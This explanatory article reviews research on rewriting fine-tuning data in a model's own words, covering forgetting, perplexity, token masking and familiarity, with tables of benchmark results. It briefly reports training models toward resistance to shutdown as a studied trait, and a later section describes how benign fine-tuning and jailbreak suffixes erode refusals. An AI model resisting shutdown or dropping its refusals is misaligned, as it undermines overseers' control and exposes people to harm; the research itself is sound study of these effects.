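# Rewriting Fine-Tuning Data in a Model's Own Words to Separate Style from Substance

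## What it means to rewrite training data in a model's own words

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word, and writes by sampling one token after another. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, then train it further to be an assistant or to do a particular job, such as solving mathematics problems. The most common form of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a reference answer written by a person or another model, and adjusts the model until it assigns those answers high probability.

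SFT often improves a model at the task it is trained on but makes it worse at others. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 19,000 correct mathematics answers from a much larger Qwen model. Its average on three mathematics tests rose from 68.3 to 69.4, but its average on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5. Most of that fall came from a test of Chinese pronoun resolution, where its score dropped from 85.2 to 74.5. Researchers use the term forgetting for this loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning and that the training did not target. Forgetting is common but not inevitable. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate, which means smaller training steps, reduces it substantially.

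Another remedy is self-rewriting, which Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The model restates each reference answer in its own words, and the developer then trains it on the restatements. This makes sense only if an answer can be reworded without changing what it conveys and if unfamiliar phrasing causes much of the harm, neither of which is obvious.

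### Loss, perplexity and the size of an update

Training lowers a number, the loss, which grows as the model gives the reference answer less probability. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the SFT loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

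A token adds nothing to the sum if its probability is 1, and a lot if its probability is near 0. The formula is the same whether the token carries a fact or a turn of phrase.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, exp(L/n). It is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty, and 50 when the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

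The correction that training makes also depends on probability. A model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the SFT loss, a training step raises the reference token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, derive this rule for a small classifier, then use that classifier to prove that style alone can cause wrong answers. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the same factor, 1 minus the probability, for language models.

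An example with invented probabilities illustrates the consequence. Suppose a model is asked "What is 2 + 2?" and assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply: 0.90 for "4", 0.05 for "The", 0.02 for "four" and 0.03 for all other tokens combined. After "The", it assigns 0.90 to "answer", then 0.95 to "is" and 0.95 to "4". The table uses natural logarithms and omits the token that ends the reply.

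| Reference answer | Token probabilities (invented) | Loss | Perplexity | Upward push on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| "The answer is 4" | 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.20 | 2.23 | 0.95 |
| "four" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 50 | 0.98 |

All three answers are correct, but "four" produces about 37 times the loss of "4" and nearly ten times the push. Training on "four" also lowers the score of "4" by 0.90, even though "4" is also correct, because the loss penalizes every token other than the reference token. In "The answer is 4", more than nine tenths of the loss comes from the first word, because the rest is easy to predict after it.

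Real answers show a similar gap. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity under Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, average perplexity was 4.83 for the reference answers, 1.69 for the model's rephrasings of them, and 1.16 for answers the model wrote without the reference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the averages were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. Perplexity also varied far more among the MATH rephrasings than among the reference answers (a variance of 9.28 against 0.81), which Wu and colleagues attribute to invented content. A rephrasing can therefore have high perplexity even under the model that wrote it.

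A large push is not always bad. A token's low probability may reflect an odd phrase, a fact that the model lacks or an error in the data, and SFT corrects hard in every case. Diao and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. If the invented model above had given 0.02 to each of fifty replies, "four" would still receive an upward push of 0.98, but the downward push would be spread across the other 49. With 0.90 on "4", most of the downward push lands on one well-established answer. Diao and colleagues call tokens with low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts", and their example is a ball that the training data label a "truncated icosahedron". When they excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy, forgetting nearly disappeared. The experiment links forgetting to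 this kind of token but does not show whether the tokens were phrasing or content. The example is both, since "truncated icosahedron" is an unusual term for a ball and also describes its shape more exactly.

### On-policy, off-policy and off-model data

Researchers also classify training text by its source. On-policy data is text sampled from the current model during training. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Off-policy data is text from any other source, including the model's own earlier outputs and its outputs under a special prompt. Off-model data consists of answers from a different model.

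A self-rewritten answer is off-policy, because the model produced it before training began and with the reference answer in view, but it is not off-model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) adopted the term "off-model" because training a model on its own rewrites of another model's responses preserved its abilities in the paper's experiments, and "off-policy" would have grouped this harmless data with the harmful data.

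Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a drawback of all off-policy training: the student learns in contexts its teacher often encounters. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, each further token can take it farther from anything in the training data. Self-rewriting probably shares this drawback in part, because a restatement that starts from a correct answer will seldom contain the mistakes the model makes on its own.

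### Style and substance

The substance of an answer is its claims, reasoning and conclusion. Its style is everything that can change while those stay the same. Liang and colleagues illustrate the division with the replies "4", "four" and "The answer is 4", which differ in style but have the same substance. Changing the answer to 5 would change the substance, whichever of the three styles was used.

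Style and substance are harder to separate in longer answers. Wu and colleagues show two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of 5x² + 3x + 4. The human solution names the roots a and b, rewrites the sum of reciprocals as (a + b)/ab, and then substitutes a + b = −3/5 and ab = 4/5. Llama's solution starts with those two values, which it attributes to Vieta's formulas, and introduces the reciprocals afterwards. Both solutions use the same two values and the same fraction.

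The order of steps is partly style and partly substance, so a rewriting method that lets the model rearrange a solution changes both. If reasoning means a set of steps and what each one depends on, then order is style, because the dependencies are identical in both versions. But the human order shows why one would want the sum and the product, while the other order leaves that unexplained. Order also matters because language models write from left to right, with each token depending on the tokens before it, so the order determines what the model has already written when it reaches a hard step.

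### The confound, and the comparison that would remove it

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on human answers and another on the model's own answers, and the second copy forgets less. Human answers differ from the model's own in wording, length, detail and correctness at once, so the familiar style is only one possible explanation. A longer answer adds more terms to the loss. A terse answer trains the model to skip steps that its own answer would have spelled out, and a wrong answer trains it to make an error.

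Filtering for correctness helps with one of these differences but can introduce another. For example, to build their self-generated data, Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each problem and kept those that agreed with the reference answer. This removes any problem the model never solves, so the remaining problems tend to be easier for it. For the rephrased data, they checked only the final answers, not the steps in between. They raise a general concern about earlier work on model-generated answers, which is that a regenerated answer may differ from the original in content as well as in perplexity.

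To isolate the effect of style, a developer would need the same content in two phrasings, one predictable to the model and one not, with equal length and correctness. The developer would train one copy of the model on each version under identical settings, then test both copies on abilities unrelated to the training. The developer would also need to check that both copies had learned the intended task equally well, since one might have forgotten less only because it learned less.

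De la Fuente and Conmy come close to this design. They started with two sets of responses by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one expressing concern for animal welfare and the other expressing resistance to shutdown. Either GPT-4.1 or the student model being trained, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote each response to make its reasons more explicit. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites. The rewriter's skill does not seem to explain this, because rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet-5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own.

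The trained trait, however, came out stronger with GPT-4.1's rewrites. GPT-4.1 may have written more forceful reasons, in which case the rewrites differed in substance as well as style. Alternatively, training on familiar text may change a model less, in both wanted and unwanted ways. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring the two separately

Researchers suspected that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style before self-rewriting was introduced. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and hypothesised that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which formats to use. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported that models fine-tuned on a broad mix of ChatGPT's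 outputs picked up its confident, well-organised style but little of its factual accuracy.

Later work has qualified the first claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 100 examples were enough to reduce errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with more data. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) objected that terms such as "knowledge" and "format" had no precise meaning. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

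Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measure topic, style and facts on the same scale. They compare pairs of documents that differ in only one of these. If documents A and B differ only in style, the average of log P(A) − log P(B) over many pairs estimates how much more probable the model makes one style than the other. In practice, this is the difference between two average losses, which researchers can track during fine-tuning.

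ChatGPT generated the pairs by rewriting 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It wrote versions on an unrelated topic, versions with the biomedical terms swapped at random so that the facts became false, and versions in casual prose and in rap. It treated 1,000 ordinary web documents in a similar way. Human annotators checked samples of 100 and judged that all the casual and rap versions followed the instructions, as did 93 of the versions with false facts. The prompts for casual prose and rap told ChatGPT to keep all terminology, so technical vocabulary was treated as content, although Zhang and Wu concede that it is also part of style.

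They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of LLaMA 2 on up to a million original abstracts. Most of the change in loss, both the fall on PubMed and the rise on web text, came from topic and style. Facts contributed a small part that grew steadily with more data. The shift towards biomedical topics and academic style was strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a document, much as the loss on "The answer is 4" is concentrated on its first word, and it needed only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Training a few hundredths of one per cent of the model's parameters was enough to produce the shift, but with large training sets this restriction limited how well the model learned facts. A higher learning rate increased the shift but had little effect on how well the model learned facts. Mixing some Wikipedia text into the training data reduced the shift only a little.

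This is good evidence that a model absorbs style quickly and easily. It is weaker evidence that style causes lost ability. The rewritten documents were used only for measurement, and no model trained on them. "Forgetting" here means a higher loss on general web text, which is close to what one would expect of any model that has come to give medical abstracts more probability. After a million abstracts at the learning rate of the main experiments, the smaller LLaMA 2 model also scored 46.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 46.6 before training, even though its probabilities for topic and style had changed a lot. At a learning rate nearly seven times higher, the score fell to 42.1.

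## Paraphrases of one answer, familiar and unfamiliar

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained models on many versions of the same answers to explain why GPT-4's solutions improved a model more than human ones did. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, a small open model, on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Human solutions raised its test score from 41.3 per cent to 43.4, and GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 59.7. They describe no filter that removed GPT-4's mistakes, so its solutions probably contained more errors than the human ones.

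### The advantage of GPT-4's answers

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second student, Llama-2-13B-chat, and with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also used algebra problems from MATH and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA, which includes reasons written by people. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training on 1,000 examples of the same task.

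| Task | Student | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Algebra | Llama 2 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama 2 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

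The code datasets were smaller, with 374 training examples for MBPP and 82 for HumanEval. On MBPP, Mistral scored higher when trained on GPT-4's answers than on human ones (35.4 against 27.6), but Llama scored about the same with either (20.2 against 20.0).

Human answers also caused more forgetting. After training on the human reasons in ECQA, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3 to 25.8 and Llama's from 35.0 to 13.2. Training instead on GPT-4's reasons for the same questions raised the scores to 46.2 and 37.9.

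One common explanation is that GPT-4 spells out more steps. Its GSM8K solutions averaged 180 tokens, against 129 for the human ones. To test this, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for explicitly step-by-step solutions, which averaged 283 tokens. Training Mistral on these lowered its score slightly, to 57.4. On algebra, the step-by-step solutions were over a third longer than GPT-4's ordinary ones, and training on them gave a score of 23.9 instead of 30.2. More detail is not always better. But all of GPT-4's mathematics solutions were longer than the human originals, so the originals may still have been too terse.

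Ren and colleagues propose a different explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, in which a model learns better from answers to which it already assigns high probability. They measure familiarity by the model's perplexity on an answer before training. The human GSM8K solutions had an average perplexity of 4.54 under Mistral, and GPT-4's had 2.35. The gap was much wider on ECQA, where the human answers averaged 51.3 and GPT-4's averaged 6.35. Ren and colleagues suggest that language models assign high probability to one another's text partly because their pretraining data overlap.

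### Paraphrases sorted by perplexity

To test the hypothesis, Ren and colleagues needed each answer in both a familiar and an unfamiliar wording. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then measured the perplexity of both versions under the student. They put the lower-perplexity version of each answer in one training set and the higher-perplexity version in another. They did the same with Claude's answers. Each cell below gives the score from the low-perplexity set first, then the score from the high-perplexity set.

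| Answers by | Student | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mistral | 60.0 / 54.7 | 30.3 / 23.1 | 72.2 / 70.2 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 42.4 / 38.0 | 15.3 / 13.1 | 65.5 / 65.4 |
| Claude | Mistral | 58.6 / 49.4 | 27.7 / 21.8 | 71.4 / 70.0 |
| Claude | Llama 2 | 43.3 / 32.6 | 13.7 / 12.1 | 67.8 / 61.9 |

The familiar version did better in all twelve comparisons. With GPT-4's answers, the effect on Llama was weak, at 4.4 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on algebra and almost nothing on ECQA. With Claude's answers, Llama lost 10.7 points on GSM8K and finished below its score before training.

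Unfamiliar wording explains only part of GPT-4's advantage over human answers. On GSM8K, the high-perplexity set had an average perplexity of 5.58 under Mistral, higher than that of the human solutions, yet it scored 11.3 points better. The change of wording lowered the score by 5.3 points, out of a total gap of 16.6. On algebra, it lowered the score by 7.2 points, out of a gap of 9.7. Something else must account for most of the gap on GSM8K, plausibly the number of steps written out.

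Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to style, reasoning that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. They don't report checking this, and they don't give the paraphrases' length or accuracy. They told GPT-4 that the answer might be wrong and that it didn't need to correct it. That should have kept old errors in place but would not have prevented new ones, such as a dropped step or a miscopied number. Claude's low-perplexity set also has exactly the same scores as its direct answers, so it probably consists of those answers. If so, the comparison is between an original and a rewording, and rewording may do harm in ways unrelated to perplexity, for example by turning a clear equation into a clumsy sentence.

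The published scores also cover only the task in the training data. They are evidence that unfamiliar wording hinders learning, but they do not show whether it increases forgetting.

Other results in the same paper fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-4 also restated the human solutions, with instructions to keep their logic. On algebra, these restatements had a higher perplexity under Mistral than GPT-4's own solutions (3.51 against 2.20), but training on them gave a slightly higher score (31.0 against 30.2). It also gave a score about 10 points higher than training on the human solutions, although the restatements were over 60 per cent longer.

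The mismatch between average perplexity and training results is larger for forgetting. In another version, GPT-4 added detail to the human ECQA reasons while keeping as much of their wording as possible. Llama's average perplexity on these expanded reasons was 5.08, slightly below the 5.33 for GPT-4's own reasons. But training on them cut Llama's GSM8K score to 13.5, almost as low as training on the human originals did, while training on GPT-4's own reasons left it at 37.9.

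Perplexity has been a better predictor across datasets. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that, for many tasks and models, training data with lower perplexity under the base model gave better results. Answer length and topic similarity were weaker predictors. But these datasets differed in content as well as wording, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the familiarity hypothesis but argues that ordinary perplexity can underestimate familiarity, and proposes a modified score.

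### Mistral's own rewrites

GPT-4's answers reflect its ability as well as its phrasing. To remove that advantage, Ren and colleagues had Mistral restate the human answers. As examples, they used two problems that Mistral had solved unaided, showing the human solution to each beside Mistral's own. They then gave Mistral every training problem with its human solution and asked for the same conversion. They left Llama 2 out because it followed such examples too poorly. In one published failure, it rewrote the examples along with the new problem.

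Mistral often reached the wrong final answer even when given the correct solution. Only 73.7 per cent of its GSM8K rewrites and 24 per cent of its algebra rewrites passed an automatic check of the final answer, compared with 91.2 per cent on ECQA. Ren and colleagues discarded the rewrites that failed, whereas some other methods use the human answer instead.

On GSM8K, Mistral scored 51.0 when trained on the surviving rewrites and 43.4 when trained on the full set of human solutions. On ECQA, the scores were 69.0 and 68.0. On algebra, the rewrites scored 19.6, slightly below the 20.6 of the human solutions, but only 240 problems remained. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on the human solutions to those same 240 problems, it scored 17.4. That 2.2-point difference is about 17 of the 752 test problems, which chance could easily produce. The GSM8K difference is much larger, but they don't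 report a run there using human solutions to only the surviving problems, and the discarded quarter was probably harder than the rest.

The check did not cover the reasoning, and another experiment on ECQA suggests that unsound reasoning can make training data worse. Mistral answered each question up to five times without seeing the human reasons, and Ren and colleagues kept one answer per question that chose the correct option. Training on these answers gave a score of 58.6, compared with 68.0 for the human answers. When they read the data, they found many cases in which Mistral had reached the correct option through unsound reasoning. Using human answers for the questions Mistral never got right gave 57.8, so the lower score was not due to missing questions.

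Mistral scored 69.0 when it restated the human reasons and 58.6 when it generated its own. It wrote the text in both cases, so the difference most likely comes from the substance of the reasons, specifically their quality. On algebra, where a correct answer is harder to guess, Mistral's own correct solutions did better than the human ones (25.7 versus 20.6).

### Minimum change

Ren and colleagues also tried to combine the student's phrasing with GPT-4's accuracy. In their "minimum change" method, the student first attempts each problem. Correct attempts go into the training set unchanged, and GPT-4 corrects the wrong ones while changing as few words as possible.

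In one example, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The student's attempt opened with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", miscounted the letters and got 312 pages. GPT-4 kept the opening and most of the layout, corrected the count to four letters a week and got the right answer, 624.

Trained on its own corrected attempts, Mistral scored 56.2 on GSM8K, 31.4 on algebra and 69.9 on ECQA, close to its results with GPT-4's answers (59.7, 30.2 and 72.2). The corrected attempts averaged 134 tokens across the five datasets, against 165 for GPT-4's answers, so extra length cannot explain why they worked about as well. They also caused much less forgetting than the human answers. Mistral scored 43.3 on GSM8K after training on its corrected ECQA attempts, compared with 25.8 after training on the human ECQA answers.

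The training text did not have to come from the student model itself. Mistral scored 54.7, 29.7 and 70.9 when trained on corrected attempts by Llama 2, which supports Ren and colleagues' view that one model's answers are familiar to other models.

In minimum change, the student supplies most of the reasoning as well as the wording, so the method does not test style alone. Ren and colleagues also note that GPT-4 often failed to correct the student's attempts properly, so the training sets still contained errors.

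### Leaving surprising tokens out of the loss

If improbable text causes the damage, a developer might not need to rewrite it. Wu and colleagues tested this with Selective Token Masking, which keeps the reference answer but excludes its most surprising tokens from the loss. Before training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, and the token's perplexity is 1 divided by that probability. The method masks every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.40), which is roughly a fifth to a quarter of all tokens. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to produce them.

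Masking removes both unexpected openings and unexpected claims. In the invented example "The answer is 4", the first word had a probability of 0.05, so masking would remove it and keep the other three tokens. If the reference answer were "The answer is 5", masking would also remove the "5", because its probability is at most 0.05 when "4" has 0.95.

Wu and colleagues compared masking to training on human answers, on answers the model wrote unaided, and on the model's rephrasings of the human answers. Each cell below shows two percentage changes relative to the original model: first the average change on tasks outside the training data, then the change on the trained task.

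| Model and trained task | Human answers | Own answers | Rephrased answers | Masked human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 / −2.2 | +3.1 / +1.6 | −5.3 / −9.6 | −0.2 / +3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 / −17.8 | +0.3 / +9.6 | −1.1 / +4.8 | −0.3 / +6.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 / −21.8 | −8.1 / +5.7 | −3.2 / −4.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 / −22.8 | −1.7 / +9.1 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −2.9 / +7.8 |

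Training Llama on a few hundred short Python programs written by humans cut its GSM8K score from 72.6 to 18.5. The score was 75.4 after training on the same programs with the surprising tokens masked.

Masking did better than rephrasing on both measures in all four rows. This suggests the model's own phrasing has no special protective effect. Rewriting may help mainly because it removes improbable tokens, in which case other ways of removing them should work too.

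The effect of masking depends on which tokens are masked. When Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of the tokens in the MBPP answers, Llama still lost 40.4 per cent on other tasks, and when they masked the least surprising quarter it lost 33.0 per cent. The result for Gemma was less clear, since random masking reduced its loss from 38.2 to 8.6 per cent. A small number of tokens seems to cause most of Gemma's loss. Masking only those with a probability below 0.001, about 6 per cent of the total, reduced the loss to 2.9 per cent.

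Wu and colleagues also trained Llama only on MBPP programs that it had written and that had failed the tests. Its MBPP score fell from 59.3 to 56.1, but its GSM8K score rose to 77.0, whereas training on correct human programs greatly lowered its GSM8K score. This shows that errors are not the cause of the forgetting, but it doesn't show that style is, because human programs may also differ from the model's in their algorithms.

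The masked models learned little, however. Llama's MBPP score rose from 59.3 to 61.1, or seven more of the 378 test problems. Its weights also changed far less than in the other runs, so it had little opportunity to forget. The L2 norm of the change was 0.55 with masking, 7.31 with rephrased answers and 17.75 with unmasked human answers.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by using other techniques to limit the change. When they trained on unmasked human answers with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, the model changed by a similar amount but still lost between 3.5 and 11.2 per cent on other tasks. Keeping the change small therefore does not prevent these losses by itself. In another run, a penalty kept the model's predictions so close to the original that the measured change was 0, yet the MBPP score still rose by 2.2 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for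 masking in the same comparison. Gains this small are weak evidence about whether a masked model can learn something new.

### What the surprising tokens contain

Wu and colleagues sorted the high-perplexity tokens in MATH solutions into numbers, symbols and words. Numbers made up a much smaller share of these tokens in the models' own solutions than in human solutions. Masking also removed many mathematical symbols, and they note that the models improved without training on these symbols.

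Numbers and operators are normally part of an answer's substance, but how predictable they are depends partly on how the solution is written. A result is easier to predict when the calculation is written out than when the writer skips it. Sorting tokens by type therefore does not separate style from substance.

Diao and colleagues sort tokens by entropy instead. They first masked confident conflicts, then developed a gentler method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning. It keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the model's entropy over its 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. A surprising token gets a high weight if the model was unsure and a low weight if the model was confident of a different token. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this matched ordinary SFT in mathematics and reduced the drop in general test scores from 4.6 points to 1.0. But it also weakens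 the correction of confident mistakes, so if a model is wrongly sure of "4", the correct "5" receives almost no weight.

A harder test is a task that the model can barely do. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on about a million Amharic sentences with English translations. Ordinary SFT raised its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 45.6 to 71.5. When they masked the 15 per cent of tokens with the highest perplexity, the score reached only 65.9. The average on eight general tests fell from 44.9 to 38.6 with ordinary SFT and to 39.1 with masking. Masking therefore lost more than a fifth of the COMET gain and prevented less than a tenth of the drop in the general average, probably because many of the high-perplexity tokens carried the content of the translation. Entropy weighting kept the whole COMET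 gain, with a score of 71.6, but the general average still fell to 38.9.

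## Self-distillation fine-tuning: the model rewrites the reference answers

Masking removes surprising tokens from the loss without replacing them. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), introduced by Yang and colleagues, replaces the whole answer with the model's own restatement of it. Distillation usually means training one model on another's outputs, but here the model trains on its own. A 2026 method with the same name has the model learn from samples it generates during training. Below, "rewriting SDFT" refers to the older method and "on-policy SDFT" to the newer one.

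### The procedure

The developer first puts the instruction and its reference answer into one prompt, with the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For mathematics the wording differs slightly, and the prompt ends by encouraging the model to think step by step. The model then samples a rewrite, ỹ. If x is the instruction, y the reference answer and P the model's probability before fine-tuning, this step is:

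ỹ ~ P(· | x, y)

Next comes a check. For a mathematics problem, the developer extracts the final answer from the rewrite and compares it with the one in the reference answer. If they agree, the rewrite becomes the training answer, y′. If they differ, the fallback is to train on the original:

y′ = ỹ if the final answers agree, and y′ = y otherwise

Training then minimizes the ordinary SFT loss, with y′ in place of y:

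L = −log P(y′ | x)

The model has the reference answer in its context when it writes the rewrite, but not when it trains on the rewrite. During training, it can therefore still assign low probability to a rewrite that relies heavily on the reference. This is probably why Wu and colleagues found that the perplexity of rephrased answers fell between that of human answers and that of answers the model wrote unaided.

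Yang and colleagues call the check a simple heuristic and specify it only for mathematics. Open-ended answers have no final value to compare. They also don't report how often they kept the original answer because the rewrite failed the check. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, Mistral got the wrong final answer in about a quarter of its GSM8K rewrites. A similar rate here would leave about a quarter of the training set in its original wording. Later rewriting pipelines handle such failures differently.

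### Effects on the trained task and on other tasks

Most experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from Meta. Yang and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and adjusts a small number of added ones, and they kept nearly all settings the same for original and rewritten answers. The training sets included GSM8K, MagiCoder (programming problems) and OpenFunctions, in which the model must turn a request into a correctly formatted call to a software tool. The table gives the percentage of test items the model got right. HumanEval is the programming test.

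| Training data | Answers | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting worked best in the tool-use run, where it prevented almost all of the drop on GSM8K and gave a slightly better tool-use score. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the model solved 22 before training, 16 after training on the original tool-use answers and 25 after training on the rewrites. These differences are large in relative terms but amount to at most nine problems.

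The coding run went less well. The model trained on the rewrites scored one problem lower on HumanEval. More seriously, the model lost most of its ability to call tools with either set of answers. Its OpenFunctions score fell from 19.6 to 3.6 with the original answers and to 8.0 with the rewrites, so rewriting prevented just over a quarter of that loss.

Yang and colleagues repeated the tool-use run with the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the original answers, its GSM8K score fell from 81.6 to 77.8 and its HumanEval score from 59.8 to 54.3. With rewrites, the scores fell only to 79.5 and 56.1. Rewriting therefore prevented about 45 per cent of the GSM8K drop and a third of the HumanEval drop, whereas with Llama 2 it had prevented nearly all of the loss. The tool-use score rose only slightly, from 41.1 to 42.9 with the original answers and 43.8 with rewrites, probably because Llama 3 was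 already fairly good at the task.

### Harmless training data and safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training can weaken these refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. They trained models for one pass through either Alpaca, a general collection of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, or Dolly, a similar collection with answers written by people. Then they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after Dolly. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent after Alpaca, and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent after Dolly. Training on 100 explicitly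 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to 80 per cent.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training on data in which the assistant always complies makes the model more compliant in general. Rewriting offers a rough way to tell these causes apart, because a rewritten answer still complies with the instruction.

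Yang and colleagues measured safety with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. They used the instructions first unmodified and then with a jailbreak, a string of text added to the end of an instruction and meant to keep the model from refusing. They measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picks the tested model's reply.

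Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat had a safe rate of 88.9 per cent under jailbreaks and a win rate of 66.0 per cent. The table shows both rates after training on the original answers and after training on the rewritten ones. The share of the loss that rewriting prevented is the difference between the two trained models' scores divided by the loss from training on the original answers. For the safe rate under jailbreaks after training on GSM8K, that is (65.58 − 54.81) / (88.85 − 54.81), or 32 per cent.

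| Training data | Safe rate under jailbreaks, original / rewritten | Share removed | Win rate, original / rewritten | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.8 / 65.6 | 32% | 23.4 / 66.7 | 102% |
| Alpaca | 52.7 / 86.2 | 93% | 27.6 / 65.1 | 97% |
| Dolly | 26.5 / 72.7 | 74% | 22.1 / 57.5 | 81% |
| LIMA | 58.1 / 78.1 | 65% | 41.3 / 59.4 | 73% |
| OpenHermes | 61.5 / 87.5 | 95% | 65.3 / 72.9 | no real loss |

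OpenHermes consists mostly of answers by GPT-4. The Dolly figures come from the main rewriting prompt. Yang and colleagues also tried a second wording of the prompt, which gave a safe rate of 69.6 and a win rate of 61.6. Their summary of the Dolly results mixes scores from both prompts.

On Alpaca, the model kept nearly all its resistance to jailbreaks while learning from thousands of answers that complied with the user. This counts against constant compliance as the main cause of the safety loss, but doesn't rule it out. Llama may have included a few refusals or warnings in its rewrites, and Yang and colleagues don't report checking for them.

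### Length, detail and leftover originals

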